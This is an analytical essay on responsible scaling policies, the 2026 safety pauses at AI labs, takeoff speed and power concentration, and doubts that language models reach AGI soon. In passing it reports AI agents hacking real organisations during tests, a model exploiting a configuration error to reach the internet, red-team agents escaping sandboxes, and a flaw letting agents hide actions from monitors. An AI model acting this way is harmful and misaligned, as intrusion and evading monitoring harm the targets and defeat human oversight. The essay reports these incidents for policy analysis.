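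One commenter called the claim "wild", arguing that the outcome depends mostly on how hard alignment is and that even perfect tests would probably gain only a few years. Christiano replied that a very good policy would require a much longer pause if alignment proved extremely hard. He also thought that a $10 trillion industry stopped for years over safety would work on the problem far harder than anyone does in normal times. Another reader pointed to how much regulation may have reduced the harm from nuclear power and medicines. The first commenter then slightly raised their estimate of the risk reduction, from a factor of about 1.15 to about 1.25.

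Christiano and the critic partly meant different things by "very good". The critic took it to mean better than about 95% of the policies one could realistically hope for. Christiano was "absolutely imagining international coordination to regulate AI development", with export controls on countries that refused to take part. He also assumed standards that would catch more than 90% of unsafe systems. He thought this would take significantly less political will than an immediate worldwide moratorium, but no company can bring about international regulation alone. The tenfold figure is therefore almost no evidence of how much a voluntary policy like Anthropic's reduces risk.

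The figure also doesn't cover everything Christiano worries about. When a reader asked about some of the other risks in his essay on doom, he said he didn't think an RSP could address them, and that very few AI policies would. If a very good policy cut his 22% for AI takeover to about 2% and left the other 24 percentage points unchanged, the chance of an irreversibly bad future would fall by less than half, from 46% to 26%.

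### Tests that miss the danger

Several commenters worried that a company might solve every problem on its list and wrongly conclude that its model was safe, because nobody had thought to test for other dangers. Christiano called this a "totally valid basis for concern" but said that critics couldn't shift the burden of proof "by fiat". They would have to persuade companies and governments that an unforeseen danger could cause a catastrophe before a lab stopped. He thought there was a well over 90% chance that Anthropic's ASL-3 threshold would trigger before an irreversible catastrophe, though he would have voted for a lower threshold or stricter protections.

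That is a reasonable answer about politics, but the critics have turned out to be largely right about the tests. A model that fails a test may be able to pass it with better prompting or more attempts. A commenter who had helped draft Anthropic's method thought it important to count a task as passed if the model succeeded as little as 10% of the time, and to spend about $1,000 of computing on each task. A year later, Anthropic admitted that some of its tests had left out basic techniques of this kind (Anthropic 2026). It had also promised a safety margin, so that a test would trigger well before a model reached the threshold, but in one field it hadn't designed the tests to establish that margin. Anthropic said that these lapses posed minimal risk.

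In February 2026, Anthropic decided that its model Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't crossed its threshold for AI that automates AI research. But it said that ruling this out was becoming harder and took more subjective judgement than it would like.

Neither Christiano nor his critics discussed whether testing itself could cause the harm. Under an RSP, testing is a precaution taken before the danger arises, yet the Hugging Face break-in happened during a test of hacking ability. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists similar cases at other companies. Anthropic reviewed 141,000 test runs and found that Claude had hacked three organisations, and Google reported that Gemini had broken into three companies during a test in May. A policy that sets protections for training and release also needs to set them for testing.

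### Whether promises weaken the demand for law

Other critics called RSPs "safety-washing". They feared that people would hear "responsible scaling" and conclude that scaling was safe, and that companies would then persuade governments to write these weak rules into law. One commenter objected less to "responsible" than to "scaling", because the name implies that scaling will continue.

Christiano conceded that the name might be wrong. But he had mostly seen people discuss RSPs in situations where the most likely alternative was less action, and he thought a specific promise was much easier to criticise than a vague one. Another commenter, who was more hopeful about the companies, said that cynics would have to wait and see. Christiano disagreed, because outsiders could already point out a policy's flaws and push for a better one, whatever the company's motives.

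Events since then modestly favour Christiano over his critics. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, company frameworks of this kind served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. These laws require developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, which is much weaker than requiring them to stop at a threshold. Anthropic says that government action has been slow and that safety has gained little traction at the federal level. It's hard to know whether Washington would have done more if companies had promised nothing, but Anthropic blames a political climate that favours competitiveness and growth, which a few voluntary policies probably didn't create.

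Responsible scaling policies can still weaken a law that relies on them. Under the Illinois audit law, for example, a company that softens its own safety framework makes its audit easier to pass.

### Version 3.0

The evidence that RSPs create urgency comes mainly from Anthropic, which has an interest in saying so. It credits its policy with pushing it to build better classifiers, and says other companies have since adopted similar ones. This is believable, since Anthropic did build the protections its policy required. But in May 2025, the month it activated ASL-3, it also widened an exemption in its security standard, which no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders stealing a model.

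On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced its entire responsible scaling policy with version 3.0, which separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The industry recommendations are strict. For instance, if AI can dramatically speed up AI research, developers should be able to show that even their own chief executives couldn't misuse it. But Anthropic says of these recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It will publish its own goals in a roadmap and grade its progress toward them, but it says they are not "hard commitments".

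The general promise to pause is gone. The remaining promises depend on the competition, and the two promises to delay apply only to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could double the pace of AI progress.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close | To delay until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
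| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk | To delay until its own protections are at least as good |
| A competitor adopts a clearly better protection that Anthropic could match at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
| It is in a close race with a careless competitor | No delay |

The situation in the last row is the most dangerous and probably the most likely. Amodei wrote in November that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

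Anthropic's main reason is that if one developer stops while others carry on, the least careful companies set the pace. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Anthropic also argued that ambiguous tests make it hard to convince anyone else to act, and that no company can meet the strictest requirements alone. RAND says its highest security level is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from the national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined its higher safety levels to be easy to meet, but said this would undermine the policy's intended spirit.

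The argument about competitors is serious. Christiano had doubts in 2023 about a pause confined to the West, and a pause at one company is weaker still. But he valued RSPs largely because they would state the conditions for stopping, and version 3.0 states conditions that will rarely apply. Anthropic was right to be open about this. The change also means that the company's earlier promise was least reliable in a close race, when it would have mattered most.

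Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, defended the change in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He noted that the company could always revise its policy, and that earlier versions warned it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. He accepted that people could easily have seen the policy as "binding ourselves to the mast". If he is right, Anthropic didn't break a binding promise, but many people overestimated how firmly it was committed.

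Version 3.0 sets a weaker standard, in Brundage's terms, but it gives outsiders more evidence. Anthropic must publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, and must admit when a model poses a significant risk even if competitors' models are just as risky. If it relies heavily on that comparison to justify going ahead, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve. Independent experts must review any heavily redacted report on highly capable models.

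Later versions of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* partly restored the language about pausing. Version 3.1, in April, clarified that Anthropic could still pause when the policy didn't require it. By version 3.4, in July, the policy had added that the company "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases, though nobody could prove a breach of this commitment because it only requires Anthropic to consider pausing.

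### The pauses of 2026

Within months, both OpenAI and Anthropic had stopped some of their work. If their written policies had caused this, each company would probably have named a threshold its model had reached and a protection it lacked.

One case looks very much like the four steps. Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026) that on 7 August OpenAI said it couldn't rule out that the model had reached the "critical" level, a threshold in its Preparedness Framework, which is OpenAI's equivalent of an RSP. It paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter controls. But the announcement came less than three weeks after OpenAI learned that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, and OpenAI might have tightened its controls without any framework.

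The other pauses that summer fit the pattern less well. On 18 August, according to Axios, OpenAI announced that it had stopped part of its training for two weeks. Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. Both companies had recently found that their models had attacked real organisations.

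OpenAI stopped training its most capable models in September after an accident in which a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, OpenAI then had teams of agents try to escape its systems. The agents found unknown software flaws, got out of their sandboxes and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after stopping.

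This was a real pause with a sensible test before the restart, but OpenAI decided for itself when the repairs were good enough. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research had separately found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review. Agents could have used one of them to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two groups that it had patched all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the groups hadn't verified the fixes.

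Anthropic's largest pause came later. On 30 November, Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next model from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes his explanation that Anthropic had decided to require better alignment and security than it had at the time, and that no incident had prompted the delay. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) describes a pause in the general release of new advanced models, which would go further than a late start to training.

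Anthropic backed the delay with staff and money. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company had already moved dozens of technical employees to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others. It had also found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems.

In one respect, the delay was what an RSP is for, since Anthropic waited because its protections weren't good enough. But Amodei, in explaining the delay, mentions no capability threshold or rule that required it. Anthropic stopped unilaterally for at least six weeks, nine months after arguing that it made little sense to promise to do so. Outside pressure may have influenced the decision more than the policy did. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, notes that criticism from the AI safety community had been growing, and also that Anthropic's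 shares jumped on the news. One day's market reaction proves little, but investors evidently didn't expect a short delay to ruin the company.

The written policies probably helped indirectly, by giving the companies staff, tests and terms for discussing pauses. Christiano was right that clear warning signs would come before a catastrophe and that companies would sometimes stop in response. But most of the signs were accidents rather than test results, and the companies chose when to stop and when to start again. All of these pauses lasted weeks, whereas the estimate of a tenfold cut in risk assumed that companies would pause for years if the problem proved hard enough.

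### Changes since October

Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records in a 19 October update that the company had met one goal almost three months early. It had built an automated system for finding ways past its biological weapons classifiers and compared the system with the people it pays to do the same work. The roadmap also promises a policy framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). Meeting the first goal early suggests that public goals can still create urgency without a threat to stop work, at least when the company chooses a goal it thinks it can reach.

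In November, Amodei went further and proposed a law that would take over much of what RSPs were meant to do. Companies would have to assess the risks before training a frontier model or using it internally. Government agencies or licensed outside groups would test the model, and regulators could block its training or release if the risk was unacceptable. The law would also limit how far AI could improve itself without human involvement. The proposal resembles the original RSP, except that a regulator could order the pause. Christiano had hoped that voluntary policies would lead to regulation in this way, but so far the proposal is only an outline by one chief executive.

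Amodei still opposes a general halt. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He believes AI can be built safely and writes that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei doesn't explain why he believes this or how he would find out that he was wrong. The original RSP was at least an attempt to address the second point, with a threshold and a test that outsiders could examine.

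thezvi supports mandatory risk reports but doubts that anyone knows how to write a requirement that a determined company couldn't game. Anthropic already has two documents, a compliance framework written for California's law and its own RSP, and thezvi takes this as a sign that companies will submit one version to satisfy the law and keep another "for real". A regulator with the power to block training would give companies a stronger reason to take the legal version seriously, but it would face the same ambiguous tests that Anthropic has struggled with since 2025.

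## How fast and how widely AI power could spread

How much a pause of a few weeks can improve safety depends on how fast takeoff is and how many competitors are close behind the company that pauses. Former lab researchers have written about both factors.

### Measuring speed by world output

Christiano's *Takeoff speeds* (2018), published while he worked at OpenAI, measures takeoff by the growth of the world economy. He calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. He also expected an eight-year doubling before the first two-year doubling.

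Output that doubles in *n* years grows by an average of 2^(1/*n*) − 1 a year, which is about 19% for a four-year doubling and 100% for a one-year doubling. At its usual growth rate of around 3%, the world economy takes more than twenty years to double. The 19% is an average, so three years at 3% followed by one at 83% would also double output in four years. A takeoff could therefore count as slow and still feel very sudden to the people living through it.

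Even a steadier slow takeoff would be quick by most standards. AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, compares Christiano's definition with an older one from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries and a fast one lasts minutes to days. *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* argues that *slow* is a confusing word for a smooth process. A smooth takeoff could easily finish earlier than a sudden one, because useful intermediate systems would earn money and help with research.

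Christiano expected a slow takeoff because it's usually easier to build a slightly worse version of something than the thing itself. If many people are trying to build extremely powerful AI, someone will build a somewhat weaker system first, and that system would already transform the economy and warfare. He thought AI that could produce 50% annual growth would probably arrive years before AI that could produce 100%. People who expect a fast takeoff mostly disagree with him about the period before extremely powerful AI, because they think weaker systems will lack something important and be far less useful.

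In November 2026, Christiano thought superintelligence could be only a year away. If that happened, extremely powerful AI would have arrived before economic growth reached anything like 50%, and his 2018 prediction would have been wrong.

World output is also a poor gauge of danger. An AI system could seize power before businesses had used it enough to affect growth figures. And if AI made half of what people buy ten times cheaper, the cost of a fixed basket of goods would fall by 45%. Making that half ten thousand times cheaper would lower the cost by 50%, so the statistics would barely differ.

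### Concentrated and distributed takeoff

Ngo proposed replacing "fast" and "slow" takeoff with a spectrum from *concentrated takeoff*, inside one organisation in one country, to *distributed takeoff*, across many organisations and countries. People who worry about a fast takeoff often do so because it might give a few people decisive power, so it's simpler to ask about power directly. They would also have to explain concretely how one lab would outcompete all the others. But the spectrum combines the number of organisations with the number of countries, and these can vary independently. For example, ten rival labs in California would be many organisations in one country.

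Matthew Barnett, in *Distinguishing ways AI can be “concentrated”*, agrees that this matters but thinks the word "concentrated" covers three different things:

- *Development*: how few organisations build the most advanced models. One could measure this by their share of computing power, revenue or research breakthroughs.
- *Service provision*: how few companies run the models for customers. A single developer could license its model to hundreds of hosts.
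- *Control*: how few people decide what the AI systems do. At one extreme, every major system obeys the US president. At the other, billions of users each direct their own.

When Barnett wrote, he saw clear signs that AI development was becoming concentrated and moderately strong evidence that service provision was too, while control looked more diffuse. Whether AI is concentrated therefore depends on which of the three is meant.

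Barnett thinks control matters most for AI takeover. A common fear is that all powerful AI systems will in effect merge into one agent with one goal. He finds this less plausible if many users can set their systems different tasks and fine-tune them, even if only a few companies build the models. This offers some protection, but copies of one model share the same training and may share its flaws. They can also work together, as OpenAI's agents did in the Hugging Face break-in.

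A reader objected that Barnett's three kinds of concentration form a chain, because whoever builds or hosts the models can cut everyone else off, and probably would during a takeoff. Barnett replied that Amazon could in principle take back the servers it rents out, but it depends on its customers' money and lets them run what they like. He said contracts and law could protect AI users too, much as a bank's customers keep control of their accounts. He conceded that governments might have had the real control all along, because they could nationalise AI, but he called that a mistake about who is in control and not a fault in his categories.

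This keeps the categories valid, but the objection is still strong as a prediction. OpenAI, for example, eventually retired GPT-4o even though users protested. A lab also needs its customers less if its best model is more valuable for internal research than for sale.

### Four combinations

Speed and spread can vary separately, which gives four kinds of takeoff. The worlds in this table are invented examples.

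| | Concentrated | Distributed |
|---|---|---|
| **Slow** | One government controls most of the world's advanced chips and runs the only frontier project. Growth climbs for a decade while other countries rent access on its terms. | Dozens of companies on several continents sell similar systems. World output doubles in four years, and every large army modernises at about the same time. |
| **Fast** | One lab automates its research in secret. Its systems far surpass everyone else's within months, while the economy outside looks normal. | Labs copy each other's discoveries within weeks. In a single year, they all go from office assistants to superhuman scientists, and no regulator can keep up with any of them. |

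Christiano opened his essay by contrasting a breakthrough within a small group with a continuous, distributed acceleration, so he was comparing the bottom-left world with the top-right one, as most people in the debate did. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* also predicts that a slow takeoff would involve more actors and spread powerful models more widely. It adds that this effect would be partly offset if takeoff began early, because the leaders would probably still be today's top companies, mostly in the West.

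### How close the competitors are

The best evidence on spread is how far ahead the leaders are. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines the results of many tests into one score. According to *Did the alignment community underestimate its power*, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B scored one point below Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in July 2024. Llama was an *open-weight* model, meaning Meta published its weights. In July 2025, Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, matched OpenAI's o3 and came within one point of the stronger o3-pro.

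A one-point difference is small. Claude Opus 4.8, in use by mid-2026, scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, so Anthropic's models have gained roughly a point a month. At that rate, Meta's open model was about a month behind. xAI, founded only in 2023, had caught up with most of what OpenAI was selling.

These comparisons favour the distributed view, but they date from 2024 and 2025 and cover only models that companies had released. Labs may keep their best models private, so the true gap could be larger than the public one. Open-weight models also spread service provision and control much more than development, since hundreds of companies could host Llama but very few could have afforded to train it.

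The present situation is somewhere in the middle by Ngo's definition. Several companies are within months of each other, so no single organisation is far ahead, but most of them are American. The strongest challenge from outside the United States in this period came from China's DeepSeek, whose open-weight model drew much attention in January 2025.

### Measuring the feedback from AI research

A lead of a few months could matter far more if AI started to speed up its own development. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) tried to work out how close AI is to a *self-sustaining acceleration*, in which progress keeps speeding up even if the number of human researchers and the supply of computing power stay fixed. Even full automation of research wouldn't guarantee this, because diminishing returns could be too strong.

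Their central loop runs from better algorithms to more capable models, from more capable models to more research, and from more research to better algorithms. Its strength is the product of three numbers, and the acceleration sustains itself if the product is greater than 1:

- *The return to research*. They measure algorithms by how little computing power it takes to train a model to a given standard. This efficiency has roughly tripled each year while research effort has also roughly tripled, so they set the return at 1.
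- *The effect of efficiency on capability*. They estimate this at 6.5, which means that tripling efficiency raises a model's ECI score by about 7 points.
- *The effect of capability on research*. This is how much more effective research effort a lab gets from each extra ECI point. Hardly anyone has measured it.

The third number must therefore be more than 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15, so each extra point must add more than about 15% to research effort. At 15%, seven points would roughly triple research effort, just enough to triple efficiency again the next year without more people or chips.

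Cunningham and colleagues estimated the real figure from a survey in which Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. They assumed that the gain had been close to zero in February 2025, 16 ECI points earlier. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, which is below the threshold. Staff would have had to become more than nine times as productive to reach it.

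Even 9% is probably too high. The survey is a self-assessment, and research speeds up less than people's work does, because it also needs computing power for experiments. A METR survey of technical workers found gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Spread over the same 16 points, those gains would be only 2–4% a point.

But the 9% is an average over more than a year, and the effect has probably been growing. If the whole fourfold gain had come from the last eight points, it would be about 19% a point, above the threshold. The threshold is uncertain too. By one estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, algorithmic efficiency rises tenfold a year. If that is right and all else is equal, the threshold falls to about 7%, and 9% would be enough. But research effort may have grown faster than threefold since coding agents arrived, which would raise the threshold. The calculation is useful for organising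 the evidence, but it is too uncertain to rule out that the acceleration has begun.

Recent evidence points towards stronger feedback. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run coding models had grown a hundredfold in six months. Anthropic compared AI and human decisions about the next step in AI research, and its Mythos Preview model beat the humans 64% of the time in April, up from 50% for its 2025 models. Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project wrote in early 2026 that AI coding had progressed faster than it expected over the previous few months. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) describes a possible upward bend in the capability curve, visible "if you squint". All of this is consistent with a strengthening loop, but labs would also run more coding models if the models were merely good value.

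### What could stop the acceleration

Cunningham and colleagues think growth spurts are likely, because AI will help with some parts of research much more than others. Suppose training a model requires two processes that use equal amounts of computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI reduced the computing power needed for that process almost to zero, overall efficiency would at most double. Progress would then slow until AI could improve the other process.

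Computing power could limit progress in other ways. Automated researchers still need computing power to run experiments. Some better algorithms may improve results only in larger training runs, so a lab could discover them quickly and then have to wait for chips. Politics can make that wait longer. In the first three months of 2026, local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects.

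AI may also become much better at AI research without becoming much better at everything else. Improvements to code, for example, are easier to check than improvements to how a hospital is run. Cunningham and colleagues consider such a narrow acceleration more likely in the near term than a broad one. If they are right, Christiano's growth measure would be a poor way to detect the start of a takeoff. They cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. Most executives could still give that answer even if a lab were well into a narrow acceleration.

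A narrow acceleration could still concentrate power. If models gain a point a month and two labs stay three months apart, the gap between their models is three points. If progress becomes ten times faster and the labs stay three months apart, the gap grows to 30 points, nearly twice the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8. The leader could then spend its extra revenue on more chips and widen the gap further, though this feedback loop through the economy is slower.

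Sharing discoveries would have the opposite effect on concentration but could speed up overall progress. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) presents a model in which a whole field becomes self-amplifying even though no single organisation is. If each unit of progress at a lab leads to another 0.6 units there, progress at an isolated lab would die away. But if it also leads to 0.5 units at one competitor, and vice versa, the total is 1.1 and progress across the two labs becomes self-amplifying. This could produce the fast, distributed world in the table, and testing each lab separately would not detect it.

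### Why gradual progress may not last

AI progress up to 2026 has mostly matched what Christiano expected. Each model has been somewhat better than the last, competitors have stayed close, and weaker systems have been useful long before stronger ones arrived. But humans did most of the research behind this progress, so it is good evidence about the period before AI takes over AI research and much weaker evidence about the period afterwards, which the takeoff debate was mainly about.

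An older argument for a sudden jump comes from evolution. Humans became vastly more capable than chimpanzees within a few million years of splitting from them, so AI might also start improving very rapidly at some point. Christiano answered that evolution hadn't been selecting chimpanzees for their ability to make technology, whereas developers try to make AI useful at every stage. Ngo criticised this answer in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, but his doubts moved him only slightly towards expecting a very fast takeoff. He was right to be cautious, because the argument rests on a single case and the evolution of a species is a poor model for the development of a product.

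A new kind of algorithm could cause a jump more directly. *Did the alignment community underestimate its power* quotes a warning from *AI 2040*, a scenario with policy plans attached, about a new design that needs perhaps a thousand times less computing power as models scale up. The scenario predicts that, without international controls, such a design would cause an extremely fast, discontinuous jump inside whichever frontier project found it first. A thousandfold gain would equal more than six years of algorithmic progress at the usual rate of threefold a year. Nobody has shown that such a design exists, but a lab that already owned enough chips could use it at once, which would remove the most reliable brake on a software acceleration.

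Outsiders might not notice in time that AI progress has become self-amplifying. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* finds that self-amplification can begin before progress visibly speeds up, and that progress can be rapid without it, so the pace of progress is weak evidence of whether it has begun. It would be more useful to know how much each new model adds to research inside a lab and how much of the research budget is spent on running AI. Cunningham and colleagues found almost no public data on that spending and have asked the companies to publish it.

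## Doubts that language models lead to AGI soon

Arguments about takeoff mostly assume that AI companies can reach human-level AI with roughly the methods they use now. Those methods centre on *large language models*, which learn to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of human writing and then get further training on particular tasks. Several prominent researchers doubt that these methods will produce AGI, or that they will do so soon. These researchers make three different claims, though people often treat them as one camp.

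| Claim | Who makes it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| AGI is further off than the labs say | Karpathy, in October 2025 | AI doing most paid work well before 2035 |
| Language models lack something that more scaling won't supply | Sutskever | Models that learn unfamiliar tasks as quickly as people do, without a new method |
| Language models are the wrong starting point | Richard Sutton and LeCun | A system built on a language model that keeps learning from experience and copes with the physical world |

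Karpathy thought language models could lead to AGI, but that it would take about ten years. Sutton thinks they are the wrong route, but he hopes to fix what he sees as their central flaw within a couple of years. Someone who rejects language models can therefore expect AGI sooner than someone who thinks they will lead to it.

### Karpathy's decade

In Patel's *Andrej Karpathy*, an interview from 17 October 2025, Karpathy said AGI was about a decade away. He used the definition he remembered from OpenAI's early days, a system that can do "any economically valuable task at human performance or better". That definition includes physical work, which most people now leave out. Karpathy considered this a major concession because he guessed that only 10–20% of the economy is work someone could do from home.

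People in the industry had been calling 2025 the year of agents, and Karpathy answered that this would be the decade of agents. The agents of the time weren't intelligent enough, couldn't operate a computer well and didn't remember what a user had told them. He thought these problems were difficult but solvable. His ten-year estimate was an intuition, based on about 15 years of watching other people's predictions come true or fail.

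He doubted that AI would soon automate AI research partly because coding agents had been little help with his recent project nanochat, about 8,000 lines of code that cover every step of building a small version of ChatGPT. He had written his own routine for coordinating eight processors during training, and the models kept trying to replace it with the standard one. He concluded that they weren't very good at writing code that nobody had written before, which is what AI researchers need.

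Karpathy also thinks *reinforcement learning*, in which a model tries things and training rewards what works, is very wasteful. Suppose a model attempts a maths problem 100 times and gets it right three times. Training then makes every step of those three attempts more likely, including the wrong turns. Marking an attempt right or wrong gives at most one bit of information, however long the attempt. He described this as "sucking supervision through a straw", though he thought earlier methods were worse.

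He had learned to distrust demonstrations while working on self-driving cars at Tesla, where each extra nine of reliability, from 90% to 99% and then to 99.9%, had taken about as much work as the one before.

### How his view changed

Karpathy's judgement of coding agents was out of date within about ten weeks. He wrote about 80% of his code by hand in November 2025 and left about 80% of it to agents in December, according to The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes "mostly in English"*. In February he said an agent had taken 30 minutes to build a video analysis dashboard that would have taken him a weekend three months earlier. He still found serious faults in the agents, which built on wrong assumptions without checking them and sometimes wrote 1,000 lines where 100 would do.

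Karpathy's work at Anthropic, speeding up research with Claude, is close to the kind of automation he had doubted. But according to *Andrej Karpathy Joins Anthropic* (Alberto, 2026), he became enthusiastic about agents in December and joined the company on 19 May, so the job doesn't explain why he changed his mind.

By October 2026 he sounded more like the people he had once accused of hype. According to Business Today's *Only 5,000 people have access to AI agents*, he wrote that a small group was experiencing "the vertigo of the curve going vertical", with systems that do years of expert work in weeks, while most professionals still saw only a modest benefit. Wallstreetcn's *刚刚，Karpathy警告：全人类对AI的认知正在彻底撕裂* reports that he attributes this gap to how reinforcement learning works and what companies choose to improve. The method works best where a computer can check the result, as in programming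 and mathematics, and companies concentrate on the abilities that earn the most money. Writing and everyday advice have neither advantage. Outsiders can't verify what he says about unreleased systems, and he now works for a company that builds them.

None of these posts gives a new date for AGI. His ten-year estimate runs until 2035, and the changes in programming don't settle whether AI will do every other job by then. But one of his main reasons for a long timeline no longer holds.

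### Longer tasks and research

The best-known measure of how agents have improved is METR's *time horizon*, the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put GPT-4 (March 2023) at 3.5 minutes and GPT-5 (August 2025) at 214 minutes. In spring 2026, METR put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at at least 16 hours. Agents have improved much faster than the phrase "decade of agents" suggests.

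METR revised its method in March 2026, which lowered these figures for recent models by up to 20%, and it says that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The figures are also based on a 50% success rate, which is below the 90% that counts as the first of Karpathy's nines. If a company gave two-day jobs to a model that succeeds at half of them, someone would still need to find out which results were wrong.

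AI agents have had mixed results in doing AI research. In two case studies, Kirgis and colleagues (2026, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 unpublished questions from researchers writing for NeurIPS, a major AI conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results. OpenAI announced in September that it had built an "automated research intern" for well-defined tasks of a few days. Help Net Security reported that people still had to step in on more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours. Two case studies and a company's own measurements are thin evidence, but they suggest that agents' ability to carry out research has improved faster than their ability to judge it.

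Even a fully automated AI researcher might not lead quickly to AGI. The AI Futures Project gives a 35–65% chance that AI will match or beat top human experts at virtually all mental tasks by the end of 2027, citing evidence that AI is speeding up research at Anthropic. Tadepalli (2026) objects in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* that people with long timelines mostly dispute a later step, from AI that excels at AI research to AI that excels at everything else, because labs may struggle to collect data in other fields. He finds this bottleneck plausible but is undecided.

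Some well-informed people still don't expect AGI soon. Patel reports that Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. But sceptics' estimates have moved earlier too. In *What I saw around the Curve, 2026*, Pariser (2026) quotes Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, as saying that "long timelines aren't what they used to be".

### Sutskever's missing ingredient

Sutskever made the second claim in an interview with Patel on 25 November 2025. He called 2020 to 2025 the "age of scaling", when labs made progress mostly by adding computing power and data, and said the field now needed fundamental research again. According to The Decoder (2025), he later clarified that scaling would keep improving models, but "something important" would still be missing.

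He thinks today's models lack *generalisation*, the ability to do well in situations unlike those in training. He compared two students of competitive programming, one who practises for 10,000 hours and becomes the best, and another who practises for 100 hours and also does very well. The second will probably have the better career, he argued, and today's models are like a more extreme version of the first. He thought a system that learns as well as a person was 5 to 20 years away, a range that includes Karpathy's estimate of a decade but starts much earlier.

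ARC-AGI-3, a test by the ARC Prize Foundation, measures something close to this. It puts a player into an unfamiliar game without instructions, and people can solve all of the games. When it came out in March 2026, the best AI score was about 0.5%. Claude Opus 5 reached 30% in July. According to the foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), Astra scored 62.7% in September on the standard set-up, which is the same for every company. On the same day it scored 99.9% on a set-up with features OpenAI had designed to manage the model's *context*, the text and other input it can see while it works.

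The model's weights are the same in both cases, and the 37-point gap comes from how it keeps track of what has happened. In his interview with Karpathy, Patel estimated that one of Meta's Llama 3 models stores about 0.07 bits in its weights for each *token*, or word fragment, it reads in training, and about 320 kilobytes for each token in its context, roughly 35 million times as much. Karpathy compared the weights to a hazy memory of something read a year ago and the context to working memory. Good software for managing context can therefore produce much of what looks like learning, at least for the length of a game, but the model is unchanged once the context is gone.

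Models have not kept failing at unfamiliar games, so Sutskever's doubts were wrong if read as a prediction that they would. But he has a good reply, because he suspected that labs design their training with well-known tests in mind, which makes scores rise faster than general ability. A company that trained a model on thousands of similar games could do very well on ARC-AGI-3 without the model becoming much better at unfamiliar office work. The modest benefit that most professionals report is consistent with this, although they may also be using weaker models or using them badly.

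The deeper part of his claim can't yet be judged because he hasn't described the missing ingredient. He told Patel that he had ideas about it but could no longer discuss such things freely. Until he describes it, his supporters can count almost any future breakthrough as what he meant.

### Sutton and learning from experience

Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning and winner of the 2024 Turing Award, helped lead DeepMind's Edmonton office until it closed in 2023. In Patel's *Richard Sutton*, an interview from 26 September 2025, he defines intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. Language models learn to predict what a person would say next, but he doesn't count this as a goal because predicting text doesn't change anything in the world. He argues that without a goal there is no right thing to say, and that a model can't learn that its output was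 wrong because it doesn't learn from what happens afterward.

He adds what he calls the *big world hypothesis*, which is that the world is far more complex than any one mind, partly because it contains other minds, so nobody can teach a system everything in advance. A new employee becomes useful by learning the habits of particular clients and colleagues, which no collection of internet text contains.

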